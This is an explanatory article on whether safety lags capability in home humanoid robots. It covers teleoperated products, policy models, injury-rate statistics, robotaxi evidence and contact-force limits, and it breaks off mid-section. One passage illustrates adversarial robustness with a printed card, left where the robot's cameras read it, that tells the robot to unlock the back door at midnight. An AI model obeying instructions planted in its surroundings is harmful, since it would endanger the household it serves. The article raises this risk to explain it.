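# Safety, alignment and adversarial robustness as limits on home and public robots

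## Home robots and how they are controlled

General-purpose home robots are mobile machines with arms and hands that do chores in rooms designed for people. Unlike a robot vacuum cleaner, which has one job and little strength, a general-purpose robot may load a dishwasher, make a bed or open the front door to a guest. The best-known models are humanoids, with a head, two arms and usually two legs. Neural networks trained on examples produce much of their behaviour, but as of December 2026 remote operators still supervise or steer many of them. How widely these robots spread depends on what they can do and whether people can safely share a room with them while they do it, and safety may turn out to be the tighter limit.

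### What a household can buy or book

The most prominent product is NEO, a two-legged humanoid from 1X, an American company with Norwegian roots. *NEO Home Robot*, the company's launch statement (Jang, Sleeper and Børnich, 2025), gave a price of $20,000, or $499 a month on subscription. NEO weighs 30 kg, has a soft body and can lift more than 68 kg. From the first day it should open doors for guests, fetch things and turn off the lights at night, and 1X promises more skills with each software update. 1X also sells teleoperation as a feature, for chores that NEO cannot do on its own. The owner schedules a session with a "1X Expert", an employee who wears a virtual-reality headset, sees through the robot's cameras and moves its arms and legs remotely.

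It is hard to tell from outside the company how much NEO does on its own. When The Wall Street Journal spent a day with it in October 2025, a remote operator performed every task, according to SlashGear's *Yes, The Neo Robot Is Real*. The Czech technology site SMARTmania reports that in an early press trial, NEO took over a minute to bring a bottle of water from the fridge and two minutes to fold one garment, and nearly fell while closing the dishwasher. This evidence is more than a year old, and 1X has since released new models for the robot.

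It is also unclear whether any customer has received a 1X robot. 1X (2026) announced in April that its factory in Hayward, California, had started full-scale production, with capacity for 10,000 robots a year. It said the first units were going to its research lab and to "internal home testing", and that customer shipments would follow during 2026. SMARTmania reports that employees got the early robots and that some American buyers should get theirs by the end of the year. Yeniçağ's *Robotlar iş gücünü sarmaya hazırlanıyor. Yüzde 432 arttı* (2026), a Turkish newspaper report on the humanoid market, places 1X among the Western firms that are still developing their products and not yet shipping widely. None of these sources reports a delivery to a paying customer. 1X says it took over 10,000 reservations in five days, each with a refundable $200 deposit.

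Tau Robotics, a San Francisco start-up, sells the work and keeps the robot. Since late July 2026 it has been sending humanoids to clean homes at $30 an hour. Selected households can book visits of one to three hours, every week, every two weeks or every four, and the company usually sends two robots, as Maxam (2026), in *San Francisco residents can now book humanoid robots for regular home cleaning*, describes. Tau's website now lists Los Angeles as well. (Reports of the price conflict. Hindustan Times' *Humanoid robots are coming* has $60 an hour, and the Italian site TecnoAndroid says that customers pay nothing. Most reports have $30, among them KTVU's *Robot house cleaning service is being offered in this Bay Area city*, which quotes the company's chief executive, Alex Koch.)

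The machine is a Unitree G1, a Chinese humanoid that Tau has adapted for housework. It is 1.32 m tall and weighs about 35 kg, according to Newsit's *Ρομπότ στο Σαν Φρανσίσκο κάνει σκούπισμα, σφουγγάρισμα και το σπίτι «λαμπίκο»*, a Greek report that draws on Reuters. It comes closest to working autonomously when vacuuming, mopping and wiping surfaces, but it needs its operator for making beds, scrubbing the toilet and loading the dishwasher. Tau has eight robots and keeps most of them for development. According to TecnoAndroid, they have worked about 160 hours over almost 100 cleanings, roughly the hours one full-time cleaner works in a month.

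At least one cleaning service runs its robots with no live human at the controls. Gatsby, another San Francisco start-up, launched it in May at a flat $150, according to PYMNTS's *$30 an Hour Buys a Robot Housekeeper in San Francisco*. In China, PrimeBOT began delivering "personal robots" on 1 October, at prices from 19,999 yuan (about $3,000), and had built 10,000 of them by 8 November, according to Global Times' *PrimeBOT's 10,000th personal robot rolls off production line*.

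1X's chief executive, Bernt Børnich, says that NEO cannot pick up very heavy, hot or sharp things, according to Road to VR's *In-home Helper Robot 'NEO' Uses Remote VR Operators to Help with Chores*, and SMARTmania adds that 1X blocks cooking entirely at first. Tau excludes ladders, outdoor work, biohazards and anything involving medication or cash, and PYMNTS reports that an adult must stay home for the full visit. Some of these exclusions may reflect what the robots cannot yet do. But a bread knife is hardly more difficult to hold than a wooden spoon, so the ban on hot and sharp things looks more like a safety decision than a limit of the robot's dexterity.

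Skill is still a limit, though. Ken Goldberg, a robotics professor at Berkeley with 40 years in the field, told ABC7 News that he would be very surprised if Tau's robots came close to cleaning a house usefully, because picking objects up off the floor is still hard for robots. One Tau customer told Reuters that the robot sprayed and wiped a surface fairly well but did less well on the bathtub.

Homes are a small part of a fast-growing market. Manufacturers shipped nearly 25,000 humanoids in the first half of 2026, compared with about 18,500 in all of 2025, according to the research firm IDC in Exame (2026). Chinese companies made more than 95% of them, and 77.9% of the total, over 19,000 robots, went to China, according to TechNode's *China accounts for 77.9% of global humanoid robot shipments in H1* (2026).

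Most of these robots do no practical work. Research and education, shows and exhibitions, and government data-collection centres accounted for 69% of the half-year's shipments, down from about 84% in 2025. That leaves about 7,700 robots for every other use, including factories and warehouses, compared with about 3,000 in all of 2025. IDC also recorded the first shipments to home consumers, which were small, cheap humanoids for children's education and companionship, according to IT之家's *IDC：今年上半年全球人形机器人出货近 2.5 万台同比增长 432.1%* (2026).

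The totals are uncertain. World Journal's *中國人形機器人上半年出貨逾1.9萬台 占全球78%* (2026) reports that Frost & Sullivan, another research firm, counts 36,000 humanoids sold in the same six months. According to Global Times (2026), China's industry ministry says that the country alone produced more than 40,000 and expects over 100,000 for the full year. Firms probably differ in what they count as a humanoid, and some of the robots produced may not have shipped yet.

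### From a request to a movement

In a typical home robot design, a spoken request such as "put the cup in the dishwasher" passes through several programs before a motor turns.

The first is a planner, a language model that breaks the request into steps for other software to carry out. Given the sentence and a camera image, it might return these steps: walk to the table, grasp the cup, walk to the dishwasher, open the door, pull out the upper rack, set the cup upside down, close the door. Google DeepMind split the work this way in a trial on a Mercedes-Benz line with Apollo 2, a humanoid from the American firm Apptronik. One model kept track of the work sequence while another controlled the arms and hands, and the robot moved metal brackets from boxes into containers with 96% success, Exame reports. That is a good result for one fixed job, but at the same rate in a kitchen, the robot would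 fail with one cup in 25.

Each step then goes to a robot policy: the program, usually a trained neural network, that turns what the robot senses into its next movements. A policy that takes camera images and a written or spoken instruction and outputs movements is a vision-language-action model, or VLA. Mathematically it is a conditional probability distribution over actions:

π(aₜ | Iₜ, qₜ, ℓ; θ)

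Here Iₜ stands for the camera images at time t, qₜ for the joint state (the angles and speeds of the robot's joints), ℓ for the instruction, such as "grasp the cup", and aₜ for the action, typically a set of target positions for the joints and fingers. θ stands for the network's adjustable parameters, often several billion numbers. The robot draws an action from the policy's distribution and carries it out. The policy gives a distribution rather than a single action because a task usually has several good solutions. For example, some people take a mug by the handle and others by the rim. If the network averaged the two, the robot would close its fingers between them and miss both.

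The parameters come mostly from imitation. People demonstrate the task, often by teleoperating the same kind of robot, and the system records at every moment what the cameras saw, how the joints stood, what the instruction was and what the demonstrator did. Training then adjusts θ to make the recorded actions as probable as possible, which means maximising the sum, over all N recorded moments i, of

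log π(aᵢ | Iᵢ, qᵢ, ℓᵢ; θ)

This explains why so many humanoids go to data-collection centres. AgiBot, the largest Chinese maker, runs a 3,000-square-metre "data factory" where people steer robots through chores in mock rooms, including an entire convenience store. Tau collects its demonstrations in customers' kitchens.

The training objective measures how far the policy departs from the demonstrator and has no term for harm, so it penalises a one-centimetre error beside a cup about as much as one beside a child's eye. The policy learns caution only to the extent that demonstrators showed it in similar situations. Small errors can also compound over a long task.

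Many VLAs also commit to several movements at once. From a single observation the policy outputs an action chunk, a run of H successive actions:

π(aₜ, aₜ₊₁, …, aₜ₊ₕ₋₁ | Iₜ, qₜ, ℓ; θ)

If the robot executes 50 actions a second and H is 50, one observation of the kitchen determines a full second of movement. Chunks give a large, slow network time to compute and make motion smoother, but they also delay the robot's reactions. If a toddler reaches for the cup a tenth of a second after the camera image, the policy will not react until the next observation unless a separate mechanism interrupts it. Designers can shorten the delay by having the robot execute only the first part of each chunk before it looks again, but this requires more computation.

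1X has tried a different approach with its World Model, introduced in January 2026. The model first generates a short video of how the task should look, then converts that video into movements. SMARTmania reports that it needs twelve seconds of computing for five seconds of motion. If the robot plans from an image taken at the start, a lot can change in the kitchen before its hand reaches a cup.

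Below the policy sits the low-level controller, which turns target positions into motor forces, commonly hundreds of times a second. For one joint, a simple and widespread rule is

torque = k × (target angle − measured angle) − d × (joint speed)

where k sets the stiffness of the joint and d damps its motion. A high k makes the arm follow its targets closely. It also makes the arm push harder against whatever stands in the way, a person included.

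A two-legged robot must also balance. NEO and the G1 are dynamically stable, meaning they stay upright only through constant powered balancing. Reaching out with the cup shifts the robot's weight forward, and pushing the dishwasher door shut pushes the robot back, so the controller must keep adjusting the hips, knees and ankles. Developers often train this skill in simulation by reinforcement learning, a form of trial and error in which the program earns a score for staying up and moving as intended. Jim Fan, who directs robotics research at Nvidia, describes a "blind gymnast" problem, in which the robot performs a practised routine superbly until it meets a kerb, a wall or a small child that was not in the simulation.

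Real products do not separate these layers cleanly. Redwood, the model that runs NEO's autonomous work, controls walking and hand movements together. The division still helps locate faults, because bad plans, grasps and steps have different causes.

In teleoperation, a person takes over the top of this chain while software still runs the bottom. At Tau, the operator drives while software helps with balance and motor control, and the operator decides when to let the robot do a task by itself and when to take over. NEO instead runs autonomously by default, and a human handles the exceptions. Some delivery robot companies use a third arrangement, in which workers in low-wage countries each watch over a small fleet.

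Each robot has its own operator, so if Tau's $30 an hour covers both of the robots that usually come, each operator brings in only $15 an hour, before the cost of the machine and the minivan. Much of the return comes from the recordings, which the company uses to train its future autonomous models. An uneventful visit is evidence that the robot and its operator are safe together, but it is little evidence of how the robot would behave without an operator.

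### Safety, alignment and adversarial robustness

In safety engineering, a hazard is a possible source of harm, such as a moving arm, a hot pan or a 30 kg body that could topple. Risk combines the severity of the harm with its likelihood. A robot that drops a plastic cup once a week poses a negligible risk, while one that tips hot oil over a child once in ten years of use poses a serious one.

A safe state is a condition the robot can enter after a fault and in which it endangers nobody. For an industrial arm on a fixed base, cutting the power and letting the brakes hold is often enough. But a dynamically stable robot falls over when it loses power. SlashGear mentions a Tesla humanoid that collapsed on camera after its operator apparently disconnected. A NEO or a G1 would first have to sit, kneel or lean on something, which takes time and a working controller, and after the fault it may have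 neither.

People often use "safe" for three properties that can come apart.

Safety in the narrow sense means that the robot does not hurt anyone. A robot can injure someone even when its instruction is harmless and its plan is correct. For example, it might turn while carrying the cup to the dishwasher, and its elbow might hit and hurt a toddler who has walked up behind it.

Alignment concerns whether the robot pursues what people want, within acceptable limits. A robot told to clear the living-room table before guests arrive might throw away a half-finished jigsaw and an unopened letter from the hospital. It would have cleared the table without injuring anyone, but no one in the house wanted those things thrown away. The limits matter because users can also want things they have no right to, such as having the robot keep a grandparent shut in a room until lunch.

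Adversarial robustness is a robot's ability to keep working correctly when someone tries to make it fail. For example, a visitor might leave a printed card on the kitchen counter with an instruction to unlock the back door at midnight, which the robot would read through its cameras. A robot could work for years without an accident and still obey the card. Ordinary household trials would be unlikely to reveal this weakness, because nobody in them is looking for inputs that make the robot fail.

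## Why the safety threshold may be harder to reach than the capability threshold

A chore robot can be worth buying long before it is very reliable. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks progress in AI, estimated in March 2026 that there would be a large consumer market for a general-purpose robot, even at about $20,000, if it could fold laundry and clean on its own with more than 90% reliability. An owner can pick up a sock that the robot missed, but no parent would accept a robot that was only 90% reliable at not scalding children.

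A home robot therefore has to meet two thresholds, one for usefulness and one for acceptable harm, and they are far apart. Suppose a robot does ten small tasks an hour, such as putting away a cup. At 90% reliability, it fails about once an hour. Suppose also, purely for illustration, that people will tolerate one serious injury per million hours of work. Then at most one task in ten million can end in a serious injury. Even at that rate, 10,000 robots working two hours a day would seriously injure about seven people a year.

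The safety threshold is also much harder to check. A company can measure a 90% success rate in a few days of trials, but it may need millions of hours to show that serious injuries are rare enough.

### What injury-free hours can prove

If a robot succeeds in 45 of 50 attempts, the 95% confidence interval for its true success rate runs from about 79% to 96%, which is precise enough for most buyers. But 50 attempts are too few to distinguish a robot that seriously injures someone once every 10,000 hours from one that is a thousand times safer, because both would almost certainly complete them without seriously injuring anyone.

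A short calculation gives the number of hours that would tell the two apart. Suppose serious injuries happen independently of each other, at a constant rate of λ per hour. The chance of getting through one hour without an injury is 1 − λ, so the chance of getting through n hours is

(1 − λ)ⁿ ≈ e^(−λn)

Now suppose that n hours have passed and nobody has been hurt. If λ were high, that would be a surprising piece of luck. The 95% upper bound is the value of λ at which a clean record this long would have had only a 5% chance:

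e^(−λn) = 0.05, which gives λ = ln(20)/n ≈ 3/n

Statisticians call this the rule of three. The true rate may be far below the bound, but the clean record alone cannot show that.

Two companies have reported enough data to apply the rule. Tau's robots have worked roughly 160 hours in homes. Agility Robotics, the American maker of a two-legged robot called Digit, reports more than 65,000 operating hours across nine facilities, according to da Costa in *A Humanoid Robot Company Just Hit Wall Street*. Neither figure comes with an injury record, so the table is based on the assumption that nobody was seriously hurt.

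| Injury-free hours | Where they come from | 95% upper bound on serious injuries |
|---|---|---|
| 160 | Tau's reported cleaning work | 1 in 53 hours |
| 65,000 | Agility's reported industrial work | 1 in about 21,700 hours |
| 3,000,000 | 10,000 home robots working two hours a day for 150 days | 1 in 1,000,000 hours |

Tau's total has probably grown since. Its co-founder Cornelia Weinzierl told MIT Technology Review that the company had completed a couple of hundred cleanings, according to Newsroom America's *MIT Technology Review Tests Humanoid Robot Cleaning Service in San Francisco* (2026). That is about twice as many cleanings as the 160-hour estimate was based on, so the bound may now be near one in 107 hours. It would be one in 213 if the original figure counted visits and two robots worked throughout each visit. Tau's robots are probably much safer than that, but they haven't worked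 enough hours to show it.

A service of this size will not collect 3 million robot-hours soon either. CBS News' *Are humanoid robots ready to scrub your kitchen* reports that Tau plans to reach 1,000 cleanings a week by 2027. If each visit lasts 1.6 hours, the average so far, and two robots work throughout, the company would collect 3,200 robot-hours a week and need 18 years to reach 3 million.

Three million hours is also a minimum, because it assumes no serious injuries. A single serious injury raises the bound from 3/n to about 4.7/n, so the company would need about 4.7 million hours to support the same claim. Estimating the rate takes far longer than bounding it. To estimate it to within 20%, a tester has to observe about (1.96/0.2)² = 96 injuries. If a robot causes one injury per million hours, that takes about 96 million hours, or 13 years for a fleet of 10,000.

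The argument comes from work on self-driving cars. *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND Corporation report by Kalra and Paddock, estimated how far autonomous cars would have to drive to demonstrate their safety. American traffic killed 1.09 people per 100 million miles. To show with 95% confidence that its cars' death rate was no higher, a company would have to drive them 275 million miles without a death. A test fleet of 100 cars, driving day and night at an average of 25 miles an hour, would take about 12.5 years to cover that distance. To measure the death rate to within 20%, the same fleet would need about 400 years.

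Injuries are much more common than deaths, so Kalra and Paddock thought that a few million miles could be enough to show an acceptable injury rate, if the cars performed perfectly. They concluded that test-driving alone could not show an acceptable death rate before the cars went on sale. They also noticed that safer cars are harder to test this way, because they produce fewer failures to count.

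### Why the hours have to come from homes

A cautious company would want evidence about rare injuries before letting robots work unattended in homes, but most of that evidence can only come from letting them do so. The training data has a similar problem. Tau told KTVU that the only way it knows to reach full autonomy is to learn from real work in real homes.

Sinha, Dixit and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Safety for Generalist Robots*, point out that testing safety in the real world is by definition unsafe, as well as slow and costly. They want developers to rely on simulation, question-and-answer tests and a limited number of physical trials. These methods can expose a robot to thousands of staged emergencies without hurting anyone. But a good simulation score is evidence about injuries only if it predicts what happens in real kitchens, and checking that requires testing in real kitchens.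 Sinha and colleagues call making such tests trustworthy the central challenge.

Operating hours are easier to accumulate in factories and warehouses, but they help less than their number suggests. Epoch AI notes that a company can design a factory around its robots and keep it stable, while a home changes constantly. Some of the most reliable robots also have little contact with people. Amazon's Vulcan, for example, an arm that picks and stows items of many shapes, works in a zone without humans.

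For injuries from contact, only the hours when somebody is within the robot's reach count, and Digit may spend little of its day that way. If, for example, people come that close during 1% of its working time, the 65,000 hours shrink to 650, and the upper bound rises to about one serious injury per 217 hours with someone in reach. Those people would also be adults at work, who can learn to keep clear of a machine. *Humanoid Robots Are Leaving Safety Cages. Proving Actual Safety Is Harder* (Koetsier, 2026) cites Erikk Cass of the data company iMerit, who says homes add children, pets, clutter, changing light and half-hidden objects.

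The rule of three uses only the robot's hours of operation and leaves out what engineers know about how they built it and how it did in earlier tests. A researcher who had reworked Kalra and Paddock's problem makes this objection in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a discussion on a mailing list for safety engineers. On this view, the useful question is how much the driving adds to the confidence that developers already had.

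Suppose that after extensive testing, engineers put the chance that their robot causes only one serious injury in 10 million hours at 90%. They leave a 10% chance that a hidden flaw makes it cause one in 10,000 hours. A robot with the flaw has only a 5% chance of getting through 30,000 hours without a serious injury. If a fleet of 10,000 robots completes a combined 30,000 hours without one, which takes a day and a half, the chance that the robot has the flaw falls from 10% to about 0.6%.

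That is a large gain from little evidence, but it depends on the starting point. If the engineers had begun at 50%, they would end at about 5%. A mediocre robot that injures someone every 500,000 hours would also pass the same 30,000-hour test 94% of the time. The researcher on the mailing list likewise grants that strong claims remain hard to prove, and that confidence after safe operation depends heavily on confidence beforehand.

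Starting with a small fleet limits how many people are hurt if the robot is less safe than expected. If the true rate is one serious injury in 10,000 hours, 100 robots working two hours a day would cause about three in 150 days, which should be enough to halt the rollout. A fleet of 10,000 would cause about 300 in the same period. However, a software update can change the robot's behaviour, which makes the hours logged before it weaker evidence of safety.

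### Driverless taxis as a precedent

Driverless taxis are the best evidence that a company can overcome this problem. By the end of June 2026, Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, had driven 271.3 million miles with no human driver. It reports 82% fewer crashes with injuries than average human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas, and 95% fewer with a serious injury or death. The 95% reduction implies about three crashes with a serious injury or death, compared with 58 for human drivers.

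Waymo has driven almost exactly the distance that Kalra and Paddock calculated for deaths, but it says it still has too few miles for a statistically significant comparison of fatal crashes. It can compare injuries because they are more common and the difference is large.

An independent study, summarised in IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), reached a similar conclusion. Researchers at the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American non-profit, examined crashes from 2021 to 2024, when Waymo's cars drove about 50 million driverless miles. They found 68% fewer crashes of the kind people would normally report to the police, and 81% fewer injury crashes. The overall crash rate was 76% lower in Phoenix but only 35% lower in San Francisco, and it was 4% higher in Austin, where the sample was small.

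These comparisons have weaknesses. Waymo's cars did not use freeways during the study, and they often drive empty, so a crash puts fewer people at risk, as The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) notes. On the second point, Waymo responds that airbag deployments, which do not depend on whether anyone is in the car, were also 82% lower. Other critics, in Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026), object that the human average includes old cars and distracted drivers, so much of the gain may come from automatic emergency braking. In the same article, Phil Koopman, a safety specialist at Carnegie Mellon University, adds that aggregate dashboards can obscure unusual cases and minor incidents. These criticisms make it less clear how much safer Waymo's cars are than a careful driver in a new car, but they seem unlikely to account for the whole difference.

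Home robots have much less evidence behind them than self-driving cars. At 25 miles an hour, the average that Kalra and Paddock assumed, Waymo's distance would take almost 11 million hours to drive. Agility's 65,000 hours are 0.6% of that. In Tau's 160 hours, a car at the same speed would cover 4,000 miles.

The taxis also took a long time. Waymo began as a Google project in 2009 and opened its driverless service to the public in Phoenix in 2020, then added San Francisco in 2022, Los Angeles in 2023 and Austin in 2024. Before each release, Waymo judges whether its cars are safe enough using a safety case, a structured argument backed by evidence that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. It then checks that judgement against the miles the cars drive. Some of the earlier evidence came from simulated reconstructions of fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona. Waymo's software avoided every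 crash when it replaced the driver who started it, and 82% when it replaced the other driver.

A robot company could copy much of this, including the expansion one city at a time, but it would have more trouble with the benchmark. Waymo can compare its cars with human drivers because police record crashes and states estimate how far people drive. There is no comparable record of how often people injure someone else per hour of housework. Robot makers also have less experience to draw on. Koetsier reports that Cass, whose company has an interest in selling data services, puts humanoids about a decade behind autonomous vehicles in the systems that let them learn from failures.

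### The case that skill is the tighter limit

Robots cannot yet do most chores, so the safety threshold is not yet what holds them back. Tau's chief executive says today's AI cannot fully control a humanoid by itself, according to Maxam. When an MIT Technology Review reporter booked a cleaning, the robot struggled on the front stairs, stalled repeatedly and left before the hour was up. Weinzierl blamed heat, which had shut down the operator's equipment. A second visit went better, though the robot left taps dripping and knocked things over, Newsroom America reports.

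NEO has had the same difficulty. In October 2025 it needed a remote operator even to vacuum, according to Fortune (2025). In *Home robots can already walk*, Vargas (2026) judged in July that NEO had impressive hardware but still needed reliable autonomy to handle everyday chores.

Success rates also tend to fall as the surroundings become less controlled. Roboticists told Epoch AI that warehouse picking robots succeed more than 99% of the time. Figure, an American humanoid maker, claimed 95% accuracy for a robot that sorted packages on a conveyor belt for an hour. Physical Intelligence, a San Francisco company whose robot policies are among the most capable, averaged about 52% on difficult manual tasks such as turning a key in a lock, even though it had collected extra task-specific training data for most of them.

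The most important test for a product is whether it works in unfamiliar homes. Of the six household tasks that Epoch AI assessed in March 2026, only folding laundry and tidying had worked reasonably reliably in homes and on objects that the robot had not seen in training. Both successes used Physical Intelligence's models. For the other four tasks, including kitchen cleaning and cooking, researchers had barely tested whether the skill carries over. Even for the two successes, it was unclear how a robot would cope with a new appliance or an unexpected situation, such as a dishwasher that is already nearly full. These results are nine months old and the field is moving fast, so the best policies may do better now.

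People who expect capability to be the first limit on robots can also argue that greater skill will bring much of the safety with it. A robot with a firmer grip drops fewer pans, and one that sees better bumps into fewer people. If so, the work that gets a robot to 90% also prevents many injuries, and there may be no separate safety barrier left at the end. Sinha and colleagues agree that developers should not separate safety from capability, but they draw the opposite lesson, that safety has to be part of the design from the start.

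But greater skill also increases exposure. A robot that can cook will work near hot oil, and one that does useful work will run for more hours with fewer people watching. If a new model halves the injury rate per hour but works 20 times as many hours, it causes ten times as many injuries. Supervision may also get worse as the robot gets better. IIHS notes that watching a partly automated car is monotonous and wears down drivers' attention, and that many drivers trust the system too much. A remote operator who has not had to intervene for a month could have the same problem. Skill also offers little protection when the robot carries out a harmful instruction.

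A further objection is that people already live with dangerous machines. Robot vacuum cleaners and lawn mowers are a $10 billion market, according to Epoch AI, and the mowers have blades. In the areas where Waymo operates, human drivers have about 0.21 crashes with a serious injury or death per million miles, or one in roughly 190,000 hours at 25 miles an hour. A limit of one serious injury per million hours would make a home robot about five times safer, per hour, than city driving. If people accepted the driving rate instead, 570,000 injury-free hours would be enough to show that robots met it, and 10,000 robots could collect those hours in a month.

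This is a good reason to doubt that one in a million is the right standard. Whether the driving rate would be acceptable depends on what the robot replaces. Driverless cars replace human drivers, who injure people often, so even a slightly safer car prevents harm. Waymo cites RAND research to make this argument against waiting for perfection. A home robot replaces a person doing the cleaning, who rarely injures anyone else seriously. But the comparison should include injuries to the cleaner, and Weinzierl argues that cleaning jobs carry a high risk of injury. A robot that spared cleaners enough injuries could justify some risk to the household, although that risk would fall on different people from the cleaners it protected.

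Whether capability or safety is the first limit a robot runs into probably depends on the chore. Cooking is far from solved, and Epoch AI notes that its worst failures carry real risk, so a cooking robot has to reach both thresholds. Weinzierl says that Tau's robot can already vacuum and mop without human help, but Tau still assigns an operator to every robot, perhaps because of the other chores on the list. Before a family could leave that robot to mop alone while a toddler plays in the next room, Tau would need to know how badly a 35 kg machine can hurt a child and how often that would happen.

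## Injury from contact and falls

The injury a 35 kg robot can cause a child depends on its speed, what it is holding and whether it falls over. Engineers know most about speed, because factory workers have worked beside robot arms for years.

### Limits on force and speed

The most detailed contact limits come from ISO/TS 15066, a 2016 specification from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) for robot arms working beside people. ISO has since merged it into ISO 10218, its main safety standard for industrial robots, according to The Robot Report's *ISO 10218 industrial robot safety standard receives major overhaul* (2025). The limits are now in part 2, ISO 10218-2:2025. Home robots do not have to meet them because the standard covers industrial settings, but the limits are still a useful benchmark.

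For most of the body, the force limit for a brief impact is twice the limit for clamping. In a brief impact, the robot strikes someone who is free to move away, and the force is gone within about half a second. Clamping traps part of the body against something fixed, such as a hand against a worktop, and the force lasts until the robot lets go. For the chest, the limit is 280 newtons (N) for a brief impact and 140 N, roughly the weight of a 14 kg object, for clamping.

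Another limit applies to pressure, which is force divided by contact area, because the same push hurts more through a fingertip than through a flat palm. At the breastbone, the limit is 120 N/cm² for clamping and 240 N/cm² for an impact, so a 280 N impact there must spread over at least 1.2 cm².

The danger from clamping depends on how hard the motors can push. 1X says NEO can lift 68 kg, which takes about 670 N, nearly five times the clamping limit for the chest. NEO weighs 30 kg, so its feet would probably slip before it could push a person against a wall that hard, but slipping would not limit a squeeze between its two arms. Software can cap the force, but only if it works correctly.

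For a brief impact, the force depends on speed. The specification gives the highest permissible speed of the robot relative to the person as

v = F/√(μk)

Here F is the force limit and k is the stiffness of the body part, meaning how many newtons it takes to compress it by a metre. μ is the reduced mass, which combines the mass of the moving robot part with the mass of the body part it hits:

1/μ = 1/m(robot) + 1/m(body)

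The formula follows from conservation of energy. The tissue has to absorb an energy of ½μv² in the collision. If it behaves like a spring, it has absorbed F²/(2k) by the time the force reaches the limit F. Setting the two energies equal gives the speed at which the force just reaches that limit.

For the chest, the specification uses F = 280 N, k = 25,000 N/m and a body mass of 40 kg. An arm with an effective mass of 4 kg then gives

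μ = (4 × 40)/(4 + 40) ≈ 3.6 kg, so v ≈ 0.93 m/s

The effective mass of an arm is half the mass of its moving parts plus whatever it carries. When the robot walks into someone, its whole body is moving, so the full 30 kg counts:

μ = (30 × 40)/(30 + 40) ≈ 17.1 kg, so v ≈ 0.43 m/s

NEO walks at about 1.4 m/s, more than three times that speed, which gives a force of about 920 N under the formula. The force in a real collision would probably be lower, because the formula treats the robot as a single rigid block, while a real robot has joints that give way and a partly soft body.

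The limits are also set near the point where pain begins, well below the forces that cause serious injury. If two adults bump chests at a combined speed of 1.4 m/s, the same formula gives about 700 N, even allowing for both chests being soft. Such collisions happen in crowded stations and rarely require medical care.

The specification has no allowance for impacts to the skull, forehead or face, so the robot must avoid hitting them at all. Some humanoids may be strong enough to cause severe head injuries. An engineer claimed in a lawsuit that Figure's robots were "powerful enough to fracture a human skull" and that the company had fired him for raising safety concerns, according to The Western Journal's *Chinese Clown Robot Nails Innocent Child* (2026), which draws on the technology site Futurism.

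### Children and frail people

The pressure limits come from an experiment at the University of Mainz, in which researchers pressed a probe against 29 places on the bodies of 100 healthy adult volunteers and increased the pressure until each began to feel pain. ISO set the limits at the 75th percentile of the results, so most volunteers began to feel pain at lower pressures. The force limits come mainly from a review of older injury research.

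No children took part, and the formula wrongly allows a robot to hit a child faster than an adult. A child's lighter body reduces μ, which raises the permissible speed. If the chest mass is 10 kg instead of 40 kg and the other values stay the same, the limit for a 30 kg robot rises from 0.43 to 0.65 m/s. The error comes from using adult values of F and k, and the specification gives none for children.

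A two-year-old is about 85 cm tall, slightly lower than a kitchen worktop. A robot that wipes the worktop or empties the dishwasher therefore moves its hands at the level of the child's head, and the specification permits no impact to the head.

For frail adults, falling after contact with a robot may be more dangerous than the contact itself. A push that a healthy worker would barely notice can knock over somebody who walks with a stick, and a fall can break a hip. The limits on force and pressure do not account for the fall. In February 2026, a humanoid about 1.6 m tall left its planned path during a show in a Chengdu shopping centre and knocked over an elderly spectator, who suffered bruising. The magazine 中国新闻周刊 (China Newsweek) reported the case in *5岁女童被踢掉4颗牙，运营方回应：是宇树机器人* (2026), an investigation into injuries at robot shows.

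### What soft covers, light arms and tendons change

A designer can raise the permissible speed by making the moving parts lighter or by making the contact softer.

A soft cover acts as a second spring in line with the person's own tissue, so the two stiffnesses combine as

1/k(total) = 1/k(body) + 1/k(cover)

Suppose the cover compresses by 1 mm for every 10 N. The combined stiffness at the chest then drops from 25,000 to about 7,100 N/m. The table shows the effect, again using the adult chest limit of 280 N. The masses and the cover are illustrative.

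| What hits the chest | Highest permissible speed |
|---|---|
| 2 kg arm, no cover | 1.28 m/s |
| 4 kg arm, no cover | 0.93 m/s |
| 4 kg arm with soft cover | 1.74 m/s |
| 4 kg arm holding a 3 kg casserole dish, which makes the contact | 0.73 m/s |
| 30 kg walking robot, no cover | 0.43 m/s |
| 30 kg walking robot with soft cover | 0.80 m/s |

With a cover, the arm can move at a useful speed, but the walking robot still cannot move at 1.4 m/s and stay within 280 N. That would require padding that compresses by about 11 cm, which would make it hard for the robot to get through a doorway. It is easier to have the robot slow down near people.

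Tendon drives reduce the effective mass of the arm. In a conventional robot arm, each joint has its own motor and gearbox, so the shoulder must move the weight of the motors further down the arm. With tendons, the motors can sit closer to the torso and pull on the joints through cables. 1X uses this arrangement in NEO.

The gearing may matter more than the weight of the motors. Behind a 100:1 gearbox, a motor spins 100 times for each turn of the joint, and its inertia at the joint grows with the square of that ratio. A small rotor with an inertia of 0.0001 kg·m² therefore adds 1 kg·m² at the joint. If the robot's hand is half a metre from the joint, a person it hits feels the equivalent of an extra 4 kg. With a 10:1 ratio, the same rotor adds only 0.04 kg. A lower ratio also makes it easier for a person to push the arm away, which helps in a clamping accident. However, the motor must then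 produce more torque itself, and drive cables can stretch and wear.

None of this helps much when the robot is holding something dangerous. The cover on the robot's arm does not shield a person from a knife in its grip. If the knife's edge touches the skin along 1 cm and is a tenth of a millimetre wide, the contact area is 0.01 cm². A push of only 5 N, the weight of half a litre of water, then produces 500 N/cm², about twice the impact limit for the breastbone.

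A hot pan can burn someone however gently the robot touches them with it. Bare metal at about 70 °C can burn skin in roughly a second, and a frying pan gets much hotter. A pan of hot oil is worse, because the robot can spill it and scald someone without touching them. These risks are a good reason for 1X's decision to keep NEO away from hot and sharp things. They also mean that a maker cannot use a good contact-safety result from tidying as evidence that its robot is safe for cooking.

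### Why cutting the power can make things worse

Almost every industrial robot has a red emergency stop button. In 2021, a robot that moved aluminium parts at Tesla's factory in Austin, Texas, pinned a software engineer, according to witnesses quoted by Infobae from a report in The Information. Another worker pressed the emergency stop. The official injury report recorded a cut to the engineer's left hand. Because the robot was on a fixed base, stopping it was unlikely to cause another accident.

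A dynamically stable robot would fall over instead, and quickly. For a stiff body without power, any small lean grows at a pace set by the time constant

τ = √(h/g)

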